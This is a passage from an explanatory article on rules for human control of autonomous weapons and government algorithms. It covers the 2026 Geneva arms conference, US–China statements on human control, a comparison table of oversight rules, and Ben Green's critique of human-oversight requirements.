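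This is the closest any prominent proposal comes to the critics' argument about unanticipated cases. According to *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the Red Cross is concerned that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike.

It is hard to decide how much prediction to require. The crew of a ship with an automatic gun cannot know which missile it will shoot down, but they know that almost anything flying straight at the ship at twice the speed of sound is a missile. If the same gun guarded a road, nobody could be nearly as sure what it would hit. A workable rule would have to require predicting the kinds of target a weapon may strike in a given place and period, since requiring prediction of each individual target would prohibit the ship's gun too.

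In November 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a similar ban, covering weapons that target people, by design or in practice, and systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The phrase "in practice" matters because a weapon programmed to attack only vehicles will still kill their drivers.

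Türk's version could be stricter because it also requires control. A missile may be predictable but impossible to recall. If "adequately controlled" means that someone can always stop the weapon, the ban would cover many guided missiles that armies have used for decades. If it means only that someone chose the target and understood the effects, the ban would allow those missiles but would probably cover a drone that searches a city for its own targets.

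Both proposals are stricter than the Pentagon's directive because they would ban some autonomous weapons even with a human supervisor. They would allow other autonomous weapons, subject to limits that keep them under human control.

### What the Geneva conference agreed

Governments had a chance to start negotiating such a treaty at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

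Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states at the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The states did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the experts have finished drafting it.

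Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the wording weakened through the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

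Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported one or were open to it. Russia and the United States were the main opponents. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also resisting binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

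Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. The United States agreed about existing law and proposed five more years of work on voluntary rules. As Edwards reports, its working paper gave several further reasons:

- Governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes.
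- A treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it, so different armies would fight under different rules.
- Nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.
- Autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians compared with weapons that lack them.

The last reason is the most important, because a ban on weapons that spare civilians would do harm. A bomb that steers itself to a chosen building plausibly kills fewer civilians than one that falls somewhere in the street. But no army appears to publish accident rates, as Waymo does for its taxis, that would let outsiders check whether autonomous weapons spare civilians. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, but they do not specify how well a commander must understand a learning machine before releasing it.

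Voluntary rules can be changed quickly, which is a fair argument for them, since a treaty written around the technology of 2026 could soon look out of date. But this flexibility also makes them easy to abandon. The United States adopted Directive 3000.09 voluntarily, and its president could order a rewrite in three months.

Supporters of a ban could now draft a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would not need Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia unless it joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn from it because they fear an invasion.

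### American and Chinese statements

The United States and China have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they signed no agreement, and neither offered the other a way to verify compliance.

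The statement covers the decision to launch, but not the warning systems that inform it. A president who responds to a false report of 2,000 missiles is still making a human decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review goes further and commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

Fewer written commitments cover other military uses of AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). China's account contained only the general principle that AI should stay "always under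 human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Even if both leaders meant what Bessent reported, being "involved" could mean very little. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, for example, were involved in the decision to fire.

### Which rules forbid full autonomy

| Rule | What counts as high stakes | What it requires | Does it forbid full autonomy there? | Status in late 2026 |
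|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Real human involvement, unless an exception applies | Yes, with broad exceptions | In force; rewording proposed in 2025 |
| Canada's directive | Level III or IV effects | A human makes the final decision | Yes | In force for federal departments |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Listed uses and safety components | People can oversee, override and stop the system | Not expressly; it requires a supervisor | Adopted; delay of 2026 starting date proposed |
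| US Directive 3000.09 | Most new autonomous weapons | Senior review and "appropriate" human judgment | No | 2023 text; rewrite ordered in June 2026 |
| Red Cross and Türk proposals | Weapons that are unpredictable or target people | A ban on these and limits on the rest | Yes, for the banned weapons | Not law |
| Anthropic's restriction | Fully autonomous weapons | No use of its models for them | Yes, for its own models | The Pentagon rejected it |
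| US–China statements, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Yes, as a stated principle | In writing, but not a treaty |
| US–China talks, 2026 | Military decisions made with AI | Human involvement, according to Bessent | Unclear | Not in any joint written statement |

Only Canada's directive uses a scale that permits less autonomy as the effects become more severe and harder to reverse. The other rules draw a single line around a kind of decision or weapon, which is easier to apply but treats everything on the same side alike. Under the AI Act, a program that ranks job applicants and one that helps run a power grid can both count as high-risk, although a mistake in the second could kill people within hours.

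### Whether a required supervisor makes matters worse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan's School of Information, thinks many of these requirements do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do well. The policies then make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because officials can point to the human as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, they can blame that person instead of the people who bought the system.

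Suppose the benefits agency's program recommends 10,000 refusals a year, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the clerks who make the final decision catch 100 of those. The other 900 people are wrongly refused, and the agency can truthfully tell each of them that a person decided the case. The program might never have won approval without the clerks, given its error rate.

Green would require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

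A defender of the existing rules can reply that the clerks still help 100 people, and that abolishing their role would not improve the program. Someone who must sign a refusal can also hear an applicant out, notice that several similar cases look odd, and explain the decision to a court. A rule such as Canada's also makes high-stakes decisions slower and more expensive to automate, which discourages agencies from trying.

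This reply is a good argument against abolishing human review, which Green does not propose. He objects to treating reviewers as a safeguard before anyone has measured how many errors they catch. The agency could measure this fairly cheaply by planting fictitious wrong refusals in the clerks' work. If the clerks caught only 20 out of 200, the agency would have to fix the program or give them more time, and could not cite their signatures as a reason to go ahead.

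He was writing about civilian government, but his criticism applies more strongly to weapons. A person who wrongly loses a benefit can appeal, so a careless clerk need not be the last human to consider the case. An officer who approves a target in a minute, relying on what the software shows, is usually the last human to consider the decision. If a requirement for human judgment helps such a weapon win approval, it could lead to more wrongful deaths than having no such requirement and refusing the weapon until its makers had shown it was reliable.
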